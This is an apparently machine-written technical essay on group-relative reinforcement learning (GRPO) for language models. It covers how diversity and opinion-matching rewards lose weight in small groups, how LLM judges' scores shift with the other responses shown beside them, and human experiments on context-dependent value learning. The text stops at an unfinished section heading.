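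Larger groups fix some diversity rewards but not others. In *Distributional Alignment Games for Answer-Level Fine-Tuning*, Mohri, Schneider and Wu (2026) derive a reward equal to the negative logarithm of an answer's share of the group, and call it a valid GRPO step towards a more even spread. In a group of two it gives no signal, because both responses always receive the same reward. The claim holds in a very large group, where an extra copy of an answer lowers the existing copies' total reward by about the same amount whether there are ten of them or a hundred, so this effect is nearly constant and cancels. They also propose a simpler reward, one minus the answer's share. With this reward, an extra copy lowers that total more when the answer is already common, so GRPO keeps only about half of the intended weight even in very large groups.

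### Matching a spread of opinions

Suppose people choose among four survey answers in shares of 45%, 30%, 15% and 10%. One suitable reward for a response is twice the share of people who chose its answer, minus the share of the other responses in the group that give the same answer. The average reward over the group is highest when the policy reproduces the human shares exactly.

With two responses per group, the second part of that reward has no effect under GRPO. If the responses agree, they earn the same reward, so their advantages are zero. If they disagree, neither is penalised for repetition, so the more popular answer gets the positive advantage, and every update that changes the policy favours it. The table shows the fixed points, calculated from the formulas that Gao and colleagues prove.

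| Training method | Answer 1 | Answer 2 | Answer 3 | Answer 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, groups of two | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| GRPO, groups of four | 72.5% | 27.5% | 0% | 0% |
| GRPO, groups of eight | 67.5% | 32.5% | 0% | 0% |
| Baseline from outside the group (α = 0) | 63.3% | 33.3% | 3.3% | 0% |
| Full credit for the effect on groupmates (α = 1) | 45% | 30% | 15% | 10% |

GRPO keeps the answers in the right order, apart from ties among those it eliminates, but it exaggerates the majority's lead. Larger groups help only a little. Answer 3 regains a nonzero share once groups exceed 11 responses, but that share stays below 3.3%, and answer 4 remains at zero for every group size.

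### What happened in training

The closest check on these predictions is an experiment by Gao and colleagues in which a 9-billion-parameter model answered with one of four letters. They assigned the letters qualities of 1, 0.5, 0.2 and 0, added a bonus for differing from the other answers in the group, and read the model's probabilities directly instead of estimating them from samples. In groups of two, GRPO put all the probability on the best letter at bonus weights of 0, 1 and 5. At a weight of 1, the best letter received 88% of the probability in groups of four and 80% in groups of eight, compared with 54% at the intended optimum. The paper's own method, Team-GRPO, which sets α to 1, ended within about one percentage point of the optimum for every letter at all three group sizes.

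A more realistic test used GlobalOpinionQA, a collection of survey questions and answers from people in many countries. The prompt asked the same model to answer as a randomly selected adult from a given country. After 200 training steps, the researchers sampled 32 answers to each of 1,154 test items from 510 questions not used in training. The error is the sum of the squared differences between the model's and the humans' answer shares, averaged over the items. It was 0.197 before training.

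| Training method | Groups of two | Groups of four | Groups of eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO without scaling | 0.491 | 0.181 | 0.179 |
| GRPO with scaling | 0.508 | 0.207 | – |
| Team-GRPO | 0.081 | 0.074 | 0.077 |

On a question with two answers, an error of 0.491 would put the model's shares off by about 50 percentage points, and an error of 0.081 would put them off by about 20. GRPO in groups of two moved the model away from human opinion, even though the reward was designed to make it match. On 97% of the test items, at least 90% of the trained model's samples gave the same answer. A baseline from outside the group gave an error of 0.131, between GRPO and Team-GRPO, as the theory predicts. All the methods used the same reward, so the comparison isolates how they assigned credit. Team-GRPO's remaining error shows that correct credit doesn't ensure an exact match on new questions.

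For open-ended answers, Gao and colleagues used NoveltyBench, which draws ten responses to each prompt and counts how many are distinct. It also calculates a *utility*, the sum of the new answers' quality, with less weight on later ones. The researchers trained on 4,000 prompts from real chatbot conversations, using the same reward as in the example of two good answers, and tested on 400 others. The figures are averages over three training runs.

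| Model | Distinct answers out of ten | Utility | Quality of first answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 4.33 | 4.01 | 7.58 |
| GRPO, groups of two | 2.65 | 3.44 | 9.04 |
| Team-GRPO, groups of two | 4.56 | 4.61 | 8.51 |
| GRPO, groups of eight | 3.51 | 4.12 | 9.07 |
| Team-GRPO, groups of eight | 4.55 | 4.68 | 8.70 |

Team-GRPO mostly preserved the model's existing variety while improving its answers. When a prompt asked for a random prime between 1 and 50, the model trained with GRPO in groups of two answered 23 in seven of ten samples, while the model trained with Team-GRPO gave six different primes. Doubling the bonus from 1 to 2 made GRPO's answers less varied, as expected from the example with unequal qualities. A separate judge, Claude Sonnet 5.5, also found Team-GRPO's answers more varied and more useful as a set than GRPO's at both group sizes.

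However, GRPO gave better first answers, so someone who asks a question once and takes the first reply would be slightly better off with it. The case for Team-GRPO depends on the value of variety, either to a person who reads several answers or across many users who would otherwise all get the same answer.

Earlier successes with GRPO and diversity rewards are consistent with these results. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct in groups of eight and measured 5.49 distinct answers on NoveltyBench, compared with 5.28 before training and 2.08 after GRPO without a diversity reward. Quality scores also rose. Its reward gives zero to a response identical to all the others in its group, while the reward that Gao and colleagues tested gives such a response its full quality score. A diversity term that strong can still work after losing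 more than half of its weight.

Anschel and colleagues trained models to pick items from a list, using groups of 32 responses, and the models learned to pick almost uniformly. When asked 500 times to name something such as a city, the 32-billion-parameter model gave 147 different answers on average, up from 24 before training. Their reward treats all valid answers as equally good, so there are no quality differences to counteract the bonus, and even a reduced bonus can push the policy towards an even spread.

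### What scaling changes

Dividing by the standard deviation doesn't restore the missing weight. In a group of two, the division keeps only the sign of the difference between the rewards, and a bonus that both responses share has already cancelled out of that difference.

In larger groups, scaling changes where training settles, but in no consistent direction. In the four-letter experiment, Gao and colleagues calculated that scaling would lower the best letter's share from 87.5% to 68.6% in groups of four and from 79.2% to 71.3% in groups of eight, but make almost no difference in groups of six. Both reductions bring the policy nearer to the intended 54%. Training closely matched the calculation in the two sizes they ran. On GlobalOpinionQA, though, scaling slightly increased the error. Across six kinds of group reward from recent methods, scaling never closed a gap between GRPO and the best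 policy, so developers can't count on it to correct the error.

### Crediting a response for what it adds

Team-GRPO asks how the group's reward would change without a given response. Write R(S) for the total reward of a set of responses S, calculated as if S were the whole group 𝒢. The advantage of response k is

$$A_k=R(\mathcal{G})-\frac{G}{G-1}\,R(\mathcal{G}\setminus\{k\})$$

which is G times the change that the response makes to the group's average reward. The first term includes the response's effect on its groupmates with a positive sign. The second acts as a baseline, and because the program calculates it without response k, it cancels from the average update as a baseline should.

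Suppose a group contains two copies of answer A and one of answer B. All three have a quality of 1, and each earns a bonus equal to the share of its groupmates that differ from it. The copies of A earn 1.5 each and B earns 2, for a total of 5. Without B, the two copies would earn 1 each, so B's advantage is 5 − 1.5 × 2 = +2. Without one of the copies, the remaining pair would earn 2 each, so each copy's advantage is 5 − 1.5 × 4 = −1. Centring alone gives B +0.33 and each copy −0.17. These advantages have the same signs but are much smaller.

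In a group of two, removing one response leaves no other response to measure distance from. In that case, Team-GRPO adds the two rewards and subtracts an estimate based on the other response and on other prompts, but not on the response being scored. For the two answers of quality 0.8, the total is 4.8 if they differ and 1.6 if they are copies, so training now distinguishes the two cases.

The extra computation is small for rewards built from distances between pairs, because the program can reuse the distances it has already calculated. A reward from a judge that reads the whole set needs G additional calls to the judge, one for each response left out. Updates also become noisier. In exact calculations at a comparable scale, their variance was 1.1 to 2.1 times that of ordinary centring for groups of four or more, and more than five times for groups of three. Using more prompts in each step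 averages out this noise but doesn't remove the error in GRPO.

*Poly-EPO* (Orney, Hamid and colleagues, 2026) also credits responses through the sets they belong to. It scores a set of solutions by its average reward multiplied by the variety of its reasoning strategies. It samples more responses than a set contains, scores many of the possible sets, and gives each response the average advantage of the sets that include it. A failed attempt can therefore earn a positive advantage if it tries a new strategy. On GlobalOpinionQA, this approach performed about as well as Team-GRPO in groups of four and eight. It can't work when the set is the whole group, which rules out groups of two.

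### When a larger bonus is enough

If a bonus loses a known share of its weight, a developer can multiply it to compensate. For a bonus that is the same in both directions and simply added to quality, the required multiplier with centring alone is

$$\frac{2(G-1)}{G-2}$$

or 3 in a group of four and 7/3 in a group of eight. In the four-letter experiment, tripling the bonus in groups of four moved GRPO almost exactly to the intended policy. No multiplier works in a group of two, where the remaining weight is zero.

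Arabi, Smith and Yadav (2026) independently derive this correction in a different way in *Sample What You Say*. They train a model to sample from a distribution described in the prompt. Each response earns twice the difference between its answer's target share and that answer's share among the other responses in its group. This doubles the penalty for repetition compared with the survey reward above. For their groups of 64, the exact multiplier is 2.03, so 2 is a close approximation.

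When the prompt described a coin that lands heads 0.5% of the time, their 1.5-billion-parameter model gave heads a probability of 68% before training and 4% after. On GlobalOpinionQA and a task of drawing coloured balls, training removed 80% to 92% of the error beyond what chance would produce, or 56% to 69% when the prompts no longer stated the probabilities. Gao and colleagues tested the same reward in smaller groups. In groups of four, where the factor should be 3, its error was 0.096, compared with 0.074 for Team-GRPO. In groups of eight, the two errors were about equal.

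A larger bonus can't fully fix a reward that multiplies quality by distance, because the two responses in a pair gain unequally from the distance between them. In calculations with graded quality scores and continuous distances, Gao and colleagues found that the best bonus weight they tried reached 11% of the optimal group reward in groups of two, 89% in groups of four, and 96% in groups of eight. The result for groups of eight may be close enough for a developer who already uses large groups.

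### Which dependence the developer wants

These results assume that the aim is to maximize the group's average reward (α = 1). Gao and colleagues accept that a developer may prefer α = 0, which credits each response for its own reward and treats its groupmates as fixed. An exact method also exists for that choice, and it compares a response's reward with the rewards its groupmates would have earned if that response had not been in the group. But they argue that no developer intends a negative α, which credits a response for lowering its groupmates' rewards.

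That seems right for diversity and opinion matching, where the choice between α = 1 and α = 0 depends on what the developer will measure. A goal for the whole set, such as reproducing a country's opinions, calls for α = 1. A win rate within the group is different because its total is fixed, so setting α to 1 would remove the signal.

A reward that depends on the group by design can make an order reversal desirable. Suppose answer A has a quality of 0.6 and answer B a quality of 0.5, and each response earns a bonus equal to the share of its groupmates that give a different answer. With α equal to 1, training settles on A 52.5% of the time and B 47.5%. If the policy can word A in two equally common ways, and the bonus correctly treats both as the same answer, each wording gets about 26%. B is then more probable than either wording of A, despite its lower quality.

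The odds between B and the original wording of A have reversed because a third response became available, which violates Luce's axiom. But the policy is treating the two wordings of A as one option, much as a commuter still drives half the time after the bus company paints some buses blue. GRPO in groups of two would remove this dependence, but it would also remove the diversity, and the two wordings of A would share all the output.

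## Checking whether the judge scores each response on its own

If a judge reads several responses together, the presence of one can change the score of another. When this happens, the scores depend on the group, as they did with the diversity bonuses, but without developers intending it. The proof that normalization preserves order then no longer applies.

### What the judge reads

A judge can read responses one at a time, in pairs, or as a whole group. The table compares these methods for a group of eight.

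| What the judge reads in one call | Calls needed | How a third response can affect two others |
|---|---|---|
| One response | 8 | Only through normalization |
| Two responses | 28 | Through each response's win rate |
| The whole group | 1 | Through the verdict itself |

When each call contains one response, the groupmates can't affect its score because the judge never receives them. Developers can lose this property without noticing when they put many items into one prompt and ask for a separate score for each, which is a common way to save money. The judge then receives the whole batch, even though the output looks like a list of individual scores.

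When the judge compares two responses at a time, its verdict on A against B can't depend on C, although their win rates can, as in the earlier decoy example. Judging every pair takes many comparisons. Comparing each response with one fixed response, called an anchor, takes fewer, and the reward then depends on the anchor rather than on the other responses in the group. *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection* (2026) found that the choice of anchor often mattered more than the choice of judge. The correlation with human judgments differed by 0.18 to 0.31 between the best and worst anchors, depending on the judge.

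A judge that reads the whole group together can reverse a preference more directly. Suppose a user asks how vaccines work. Response P is accurate but dry, Q is vivid but contains a small error, and R is like Q but has several more errors. A judge that reads them separately scores them 7, 6 and 3. When it reads them together, Q looks careful beside R, and the judge raises Q's score to 8, above P's.

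| Response | Score alone | Advantage | Score in the group | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 7 | +0.98 | 7 | +0.46 |
| Q | 6 | +0.39 | 8 | +0.93 |
| R | 3 | −1.37 | 3 | −1.39 |

The scores of P and Q have swapped before normalization. Unlike the reversal in the earlier decoy example, this one doesn't require judges who disagree, because a single judge's scores for P and Q depend on whether R is present.

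### The case for judging responses together

Scores given one at a time are often inconsistent and do little to separate better responses from worse ones. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) had 12 judge models score each response ten times, and at least a fifth of the scores differed from the judge's most frequent score for that response. The scores were also bunched near the top of the scale, with responses known to be preferred usually getting more than 8 out of 10 and rejected ones only slightly less. On a five-point scale, a 70-billion-parameter Llama judge scored the preferred response higher only 50.1% of the time, partly because it often gave both responses the same score.

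In GRPO, a group of equal scores gives the model nothing to learn from, and a group of nearly equal scores magnifies scoring errors. Comparing responses directly can reveal differences that separate scores miss. *TrustJudge* (2025) calls a judge inconsistent if it gives two responses the same score but picks a winner when it compares them.

The best method may depend on the judge's size. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) recommends comparing pairs or ranking the whole list for large judges, and scoring one response at a time for small ones. It also found that averaging the possible scores, weighted by the probability the judge assigns to each, works better than taking the most likely score, because it produces fewer ties. Developers can therefore reduce ties, one of the problems with individual scoring, without showing the judge the other responses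 in the group.

In *Prioritizing the Best*, Jia, Zhang and Jiang (2026) argue for judging responses jointly within GRPO. They trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that reads images and text, on questions with checkable answers. Rewarding only the final answer led to responses whose reasoning contradicted that answer. In one example, the model derived −11 and then answered 10. To discourage this, they had a second model, gpt-oss-20b, judge the reasoning, either by scoring each response separately or by ranking all the correct responses in a group together.

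| Reward used in training | Correct answers | Correct answers with consistent reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 49.0% | 47.3% |
| Final answer only | 53.6% | 47.4% |
| Answer and separate reasoning scores | 53.8% | 52.3% |
| Answer and joint ranking | 55.9% | 54.7% |

Joint ranking did best, but most of the gain in consistent reasoning came from judging the reasoning at all. The last two methods differed both in how the judge read the responses and in which responses the reward covered, since the ranking reward applied only to those with correct answers.

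The same difference complicates the stability test by Jia and colleagues. They sampled eight responses to each of 500 prompts and calculated the rewards four times. The average variance of a response's reward fell from 0.026 with separate scores to 0.016 with joint ranking. But the ranking reward is always zero for a wrong answer, so those rewards don't vary. If about 38% of the responses were wrong, this could explain the whole reduction even if the judge was just as noisy on the others. Low variance also doesn't show that a reward separates good responses from bad ones, because a judge that gave every response 0.5 would produce zero variance.

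Joint ranking did less well in another comparison. *Voting with the Graph* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) trained a 14-billion-parameter model with Qwen3-32B as the judge. Listwise ranking raised the model's score on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult user requests, only from 49.1 to 49.4. The paper's own method, which judges every pair and then removes contradictions, reached 52.9.

The contradictions are preference cycles within a single judge's verdicts. With four responses per prompt, Liu and colleagues found at least one cycle in 5.0% of cases for GPT-5.2 and 8.2% for DeepSeek-V3.2. Their method finds an overall order that fits most of the verdicts and discards those that conflict with it, so it can overrule the verdict on two responses because of how they compared with others. This is useful if the cycle came from random error, as Liu and colleagues assume, but it hides a real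 conflict if the judge repeats the same circular verdicts every time.

### How ranks become rewards

GRPO needs numerical rewards, so Jia and colleagues convert the ranking into each correct response's win rate against the other correct ones, counting a tie as half a win. If A is first, B and C tie, and D is last, they score 1, 0.5, 0.5 and 0. Subtracting the mean gives +0.5, 0, 0 and −0.5, which the program adds to the reward of 1 for a correct answer. Even the worst correct response therefore gets 0.5 in total, while a wrong one gets 0, so any reversal caused by the judge can affect only the order among correct responses.

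Niu, He and colleagues (2026), in *From Absolute to Relative*, use a reward model that reads several responses and outputs their order. For tasks without an answer key, a response with rank r, where 1 is best, receives

$$\frac{r_{\max}-r}{r_{\max}-1}$$

where r_max is the lowest rank. Four responses get 1, 0.67, 0.33 and 0, whatever the differences in quality between them.

This even spacing can change which responses training reinforces. Suppose four responses have true qualities of 0.90, 0.89, 0.88 and 0.20. Normalizing those numbers gives advantages of +0.61, +0.58, +0.54 and −1.73, so training reinforces the three good responses. Normalizing the ranks gives +1.34, +0.45, −0.45 and −1.34, so training discourages the third response even though it is almost as good as the best. Ranking protects training from a judge whose scores are badly scaled, but it discards how close the three good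 responses were. Allowing ties recovers some of that information if the judge uses them.

Changing the spacing made little difference. Jia and colleagues tried four ways of converting the same rankings into rewards, including ones that favoured the top response more strongly, and the share of correct answers with consistent reasoning stayed between 53.2% and 54.7%. But all four started from ranks, so none could reflect how strongly the judge preferred one response to another.

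Niu and colleagues' ranking model reads four responses at a time, but their training groups contain eight. The program splits each group in two, has the model rank each half, and merges the results by correctness and length first, then by the model's ranks. When correctness and length don't settle the order, the second-best response in a strong half can end up below the best response in a weak half, even if it is better and the model ranked both halves correctly. Random splits would average this out over many groups, so it adds noise more than lasting bias.

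On a writing benchmark, the ranking model raised a small model's score to 81.3, compared with 72.9 and 73.1 with two ordinary reward models. Converting those reward models' scores to ranks added only 0.8 and 1.6 points. As with Pref-GRPO, most of the improvement came from using a different judge, which may have been better for reasons unrelated to reading responses together.

### How much the rest of the prompt changes a verdict

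Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Judged in Company*, tested how much a model's verdict on an item depends on the other items in the prompt. They used 2,000 items for each of three tasks: rating the harm in social-media comments, marking students' short answers, and giving reviews a star rating. Five open-weight models judged every item alone and in batches of 25, with the items randomly divided into batches three times. The researchers recorded a yes-or-no decision for each item, such as whether a student's answer was correct.

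They also made trivial changes to the prompts, renaming the item labels or rewording the instruction. The last column shows how many more decisions changed with new batches than with whichever of these edits changed more.

| Judges and task | Decisions changed by new batches | Excess over trivial edits |
|---|---|---|
| 4–9 billion parameters, harm and marking | 11–22% | 6.5–13.3 points |
| 14–32 billion parameters, harm and marking | 6–15% | 4.2–9.1 points |
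| 4–9 billion parameters, star ratings | 2.9–3.9% | 1.4–2.0 points |

One model marked a student's answer correct when judging it alone, partly correct in two batches, and correct again in a third. Each time, it gave its verdict a probability of at least 85%. Checking overall accuracy would not reveal most of these changes, because changes in different directions largely cancel out. On the harm and marking tasks, batching barely changed how well the smaller models separated positive from negative cases.

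Training groups are usually smaller than 25, but smaller batches helped less than one might expect. With five items per prompt, 9% to 16% of the model's decisions still differed from those it made when judging each item alone.

The order of the items and the position of the judged item caused most of the variation, while the choice of other items in the batch accounted for 11% to 22%. This smaller effect is more worrying for GRPO. Shuffling the responses can average out position effects over many groups, but it can't remove the effect of the other responses if the policy keeps producing the same kinds of responses. After a majority vote over nine orders of each batch, 52% to 60% of the changed decisions remained.

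The batches also shifted some verdicts consistently. Even the majority verdict from fifteen random batches differed from the verdict on the item alone in 8.4% to 17.8% of cases. When the two disagreed, the majority matched the human label more than half the time in four of the ten combinations of model and task, so judging an item alone was not always more accurate.

Xie and Alanwar traced the effect by editing the judge's partly written output. Swapping in another batch's texts changed 9% to 26% of decisions, and swapping in only the earlier verdicts changed 7% to 23%. So a judge that writes its scores one after another is also influenced by the scores it has already written.

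Their mathematical model explains why small influences change so many decisions. If the other items account for just 1% of the variance in a judge's underlying scores, they flip 4.5% of decisions when the threshold is at the median. Ranking has the same problem, because deciding which of two similar responses goes first is also a yes-or-no decision. Spacing the ranks evenly then gives a tiny difference the same weight as a large one.

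The items in these batches were unrelated, and the prompt did not ask the judge to compare them. The effect could well be larger when the items are competing answers to the same question, but the experiment didn't test that. *Equal Ranking Quality, Different Decisions* (2026) notes that earlier work has documented this kind of effect in reward models and judges that score responses side by side, where a response's score can depend on both its position and the other responses shown with it.

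### Judges that move in opposite directions

In *The Judge is Part of the Experiment*, Guerra, Qu and Hu (2026) had a judge rate the same answer from 1 to 5 twice, changing only whether the judge could see six people's views on the question. The views were all correct, all wrong, or evenly split. The questions came from three benchmarks, 500 from each. Four open-weight models wrote and judged the answers, and two OpenAI models also judged answers to one benchmark, TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions.

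The table shows the estimated effects on TruthfulQA. A positive number means the judge rated the same answer higher beside correct views and lower beside wrong ones. A negative number means the reverse.

| Judge | Effect of the other views |
|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | +0.637 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −0.008 |
| GPT-4o | −0.096 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | −0.172 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.237 |
| Gemma-2-9B | −0.327 |

These numbers are changes in log-odds, not points on the rating scale. Six correct views multiplied the odds of a rating above any given level by about 1.9 for Mistral and about 0.72 for Gemma. Guerra and colleagues estimated the OpenAI models separately on less data, so the effect sizes for those models are not directly comparable with the others.

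Changing the judge can therefore reverse the direction of the effect, and averaging several judges can hide it. Guerra and colleagues warn that a model trained with such a judge as its reward may inherit the judge's dependence. The risk is narrower in GRPO, because if correct groupmates lower every response's score by the same amount, centring removes the change. The order of the responses can reverse only if the groupmates affect some scores more than others, which this experiment did not measure.

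### Decoys in the judge's prompt

A decoy is designed to have that uneven effect. Early tests gave mixed results. In *Instructed to Bias*, Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues (2023) asked models to choose between products described by price and quality, then added a decoy that was inferior to one of them, the target. With Mistral-7B, the decoy raised the more expensive target's share of choices by 3 percentage points before instruction tuning and 24 after. With Flan-T5, it raised the share for cheaper targets but lowered it for more expensive ones.

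The clearest early evidence comes from *Irrelevant Alternatives Bias Large Language Model Hiring Decisions* (Valkanova and Yordanov, 2024), in which GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 acted as recruiters for six jobs. For a nursing post, one candidate had 3 years of experience in clinical decision-making and 6 in patient care, while the competitor had 6 and 3. The decoy had 2 and 5, which made it worse than the first candidate in both respects but better than the competitor in patient care. Both models strongly favoured candidates in certain places in the order, so the researchers tried every order.

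The decoy made both models more likely to choose the candidate who dominated it, in every job except mechanical engineer for GPT-4. Moving the decoy produced the effect there too. GPT-4 also showed a compromise effect, as did GPT-3.5, though less clearly. Explicitly warning the models about decoys did not reliably help. Valkanova and Yordanov point out that applicants could exploit the decoy effect by submitting a second, slightly worse CV.

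These models are now old, and the candidates were little more than pairs of numbers, which is also the format that produces the strongest attraction effects in people. *One Worse Image Flips the Winner* (2026) is a closer test for current judges. It found that adding an image worse than both contenders can change which one a multimodal judge picks. Its decoys lose to both contenders in pairwise comparisons, whichever image comes first. The researchers searched for effective decoys, so the results show what a judge is vulnerable to but don't measure how often an ordinary group would cause a reversal.

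Newer models are not necessarily less sensitive to context. *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?* (2026) tested 12 models and found that contextual cues still strongly affected the choices of frontier models, sometimes more so when the models reasoned step by step. The study varied cues in the question rather than adding options, so its results are a reason to test a new judge but don't predict how a decoy would affect that judge.

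### A stable judge can still be wrong

Lower variance is an advantage, but random and consistent errors affect training differently. Random errors mostly cancel over many groups, although scaling can cause reversals when some scores are noisier than others. An error that always favours the same kind of response persists across groups and keeps affecting training.

At the variances Jia and colleagues measured, a consistent error can easily outweigh the gain in stability from joint ranking. Suppose joint ranking reduces the variance from 0.026 to 0.016, but the usual groupmates also shift a response's reward by 0.1. The average squared error is then 0.016 + 0.1², or 0.026, the same as with separate scoring. If the rewards are averaged over 100 independent groups, the squared error falls to 0.00026 with separate scoring but only to about 0.010 with joint ranking, nearly all of it from the shift.

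Their stability test could not detect such a shift because the groupmates were the same in all four runs. A judge that always overrated Q when R was in the group would have looked stable. Agreement between judges is also weak evidence that there was no shift. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that nine judges from seven model families made such similar mistakes that they were worth only about two or three independent votes.

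Judging responses together makes the most sense when their individual scores are nearly tied and an answer key limits the damage from a bad ranking. Without an answer key, a developer should check how much the other responses in the group affect the judge's assessment of each response before assuming that assessment is stable.

### Rescoring a response among different groupmates

The basic check is to score one response several times in one group, then several times in a group with different responses. The variation in its scores within each group measures the noise from repeated scoring. If its average score differs between the groups by more than that noise can explain, the judge is not scoring the response on its own. *Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?* (2026) likewise compares the effect of an added option with the variation between identical calls.

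Suppose a response gets these scores from a judge that scores the whole group together, with the response in the same position each time.

| Groupmates | Four repeated scores | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Set 1 | 6, 6, 7, 7 | 6.50 |
| Set 2 | 7, 7, 7, 7 | 7.00 |
| Set 3 | 7, 7, 7, 8 | 7.25 |
| Set 4 | 7, 8, 8, 8 | 7.75 |
| Set 5 | 8, 8, 8, 8 | 8.00 |

Let W be the average variance within a set, n the number of repeats, and V the variance of the set averages. Some of V comes from repeat noise, so the variance caused by the groupmates is approximately

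$$V-\frac{W}{n}$$

Here V is 0.36, W is 0.17 and n is 4, which leaves a variance of about 0.31 due to the groupmates. The standard deviation is 0.56 points from changing the groupmates and 0.41 from repeating the same call, so the groupmates affect this score more than chance variation between calls does. A full check should repeat this for many responses, since five sets give only a rough estimate for a single response.

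If the judge always gives the same output for the same prompt, the repeats will show no noise, so even a trivial influence will look important. Slightly rewording the instruction gives a better baseline, as in Xie and Alanwar's experiment.

To find out whether the shift matters for training, the developer should keep the same two responses in every group and track the difference between their scores. This removes any change that affects both equally. Keeping the same pair also works for a judge that outputs ranks. A response should fall from second to fifth when three better ones join the group, but the order of the two original responses shouldn't change.

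For a judge that ranks responses, the developer measures how often the order of a pair reverses when the other responses in the group are replaced, then subtracts how often it reverses when the same call is repeated. If these rates are 15% and 5%, a test of 200 pairs would estimate the 10-point difference with a standard error of about 3 points.

Scoring two responses alongside randomly sampled ones shows how much the rest of the group affects their scores in ordinary training. To test for a decoy effect, the developer can add a slightly worse version of one response, then replace it with a slightly worse version of the other. If each response tends to do better when its own worse version is present, the judge has a consistent bias that more repeats won't remove.

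The prompts and groupmates should come from the training run, including later checkpoints, because the policy's responses change as it learns. A judge that passes on one kind of question may fail on another. In Guerra and colleagues' study, Qwen2.5-7B showed almost no effect on TruthfulQA but an effect of +0.46 on a benchmark of school science questions.

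## Testing a trained model for dependence on its comparison set

Rescoring a response among different groupmates tests only the judge. An experiment on the trained model is needed to show whether the groupmates had a lasting effect on the model's own preferences.

Developers can borrow two experiments from research on choice. In a *transfer test*, a learner meets options in separate groups, then chooses between options that never appeared together. This detects the effects of earlier comparison sets, including which other options were in each group. In an *added-option test*, the experimenter measures the odds of choosing one option over another, adds a third option, and measures the same odds again. This detects the effects of the options currently available. Because the tests detect different effects, a model could pass one and fail the other.

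### Choices between options that never met

*Reference-point centering and range-adaptation enhance human reinforcement learning* (Bavard, Lebreton and colleagues, 2018) reports a transfer test on 60 people. On each trial, participants chose between two abstract symbols, always shown in the same pairs, and won or lost money. In the rich pair, one symbol paid 1 euro 75% of the time and the other 25% of the time. The poor pair had the same chances but paid only 10 cents. Two more pairs involved losses of the same sizes. Participants saw each pair 20 times per session. Then, without warning, they were tested on all 28 possible pairings of the eight symbols from the last session, choosing one symbol from each pairing four times without feedback.

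Participants chose the poor pair's better symbol, worth 0.075 euros on average, in 71% of the trials where it appeared. They chose the rich pair's worse symbol, worth 0.25 euros on average, in only 41%. These rates cover all the combinations, but participants also preferred the less valuable symbol when these two appeared together. They even chose a symbol that lost 2.5 cents on average more often than one that gained 2.5 cents.

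Bavard and colleagues compared several models of how people learn such values. In each, the learner keeps an estimate of every symbol's worth and moves it part of the way towards each new payoff. The absolute model uses the payoff R in euros. The relative model first converts it to

$$R_{\text{rel}}=\frac{R}{|V|}+\max\left(0,\frac{-V}{|V|}\right)$$

where V is the first nonzero payoff the learner saw from that pair. The better outcome then always counts as 1 and the worse as 0. In the poor pair, for example, winning 10 cents becomes 0.1/0.1 = 1. In a pair with losses, V is negative, so a loss becomes −1 + 1 = 0 and avoiding it becomes 0 + 1 = 1. The hybrid model mixes the two, with a weight ω between 0 and 1:

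$$R_{\text{hyb}}=\omega R_{\text{rel}}+(1-\omega)R$$

Under the relative model, the poor pair's better symbol has a value of 0.75 and the rich pair's worse symbol has a value of 0.25. The hybrid model reverses their true order when 0.75ω + 0.075(1 − ω) exceeds 0.25, which requires a weight ω above about 0.26. The average ω fitted to the transfer choices was 0.50.

The hybrid model fitted best. The absolute model predicted too large an effect of payoff size, and the relative model too small an effect. People with a higher ω did better on the 10-cent pairs during learning and worse in the transfer test. ω was higher in an experiment where, on half of the trials, participants saw the payoff of the symbol they hadn't chosen (0.58, compared with 0.34). GRPO always has that information, since it uses the score of every response in the group.

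Another model stored payoffs in euros and normalized them only at the moment of choice. It could not explain the reversals, because the stored values remained in the right order. So the comparison set seems to have affected what participants learned, not only how they chose. *The timescale and direction of influence of a third inferior alternative* (Tohidi-Moghaddam and Tsetsos, 2025) supports this conclusion. Participants in that study stated the values of three options before choosing, and the stated values already depended on the context.

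*Outcome context-dependence is not WEIRD* (Anlló, Bavard and colleagues, 2023) also found the reversal in a similar experiment with 561 people in 11 countries. In the key choice, one option was worth 2.5 points on average and the other 0.75. Participants chose the more valuable one only 33% of the time, and less than half the time in every country. When the researchers described the same options as lotteries with stated odds, participants chose the more valuable one 60% of the time, so a general dislike of risk doesn't explain the reversal. INCIA's *Humans and Rats* (2026) reports a study that found the same bias in rats.

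### Rescaling or the satisfaction of winning

*Intrinsic rewards explain context-sensitive valuation in reinforcement learning* (Molinaro and Collins, 2023) proposes an alternative explanation to payoff rescaling, in which people get an extra, internal reward for picking the best option available. The two explanations lead to the same formula in Bavard and colleagues' experiment, so Molinaro and Collins designed a new experiment to distinguish them.

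Their participants learned about two sets of three options, worth 14, 50 and 86 points on average in both sets. The full sets appeared equally often, but one set's middle option also appeared 20 times with only the worst option, and the other's 20 times with only the best. Rescaling by each set's range predicts no preference between the middle options, since the sets have the same range. The internal reward predicts a preference for the one paired with the worst option, because it was more often the better choice. When choosing between the two middle options, participants picked that one 76% of the time, and the result was replicated in a new sample and in a control experiment.

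GRPO's formula makes the same prediction as the internal reward. A middle option gets an advantage of +1 when compared with only the worst option, −1 with only the best, and 0 in the full set. Over the training trials, one middle option averages +0.5 and the other −0.5. The shared prediction doesn't mean that people learn the way GRPO does. The design is a good template for testing a language model because the two middle options have equal value and differ only in their neighbours, so a consistent preference between them must come from the neighbours.

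Klein, Ullsperger and Jocham (2017) used the same idea earlier, in *Learning relative values in the striatum induces violations of normative decision making*. Participants learned about two options that each paid out 80% of the time, one beside an option that paid out 20% of the time and the other beside an option that paid out 60%. They preferred the one they had learned about beside the 20% option. In another experiment, participants preferred a 60% option they had learned about beside a 10% option to an 80% option they had learned about beside a 70% option.

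Habit is another possible cause, since people choose the winner of each pair more often during learning. *Action repetition biases choice in context-dependent decision-making* argues for this explanation. However, Klein and colleagues found that how often participants had chosen an option did not predict their preference between the two 80% options.

### What GRPO would do with the same options

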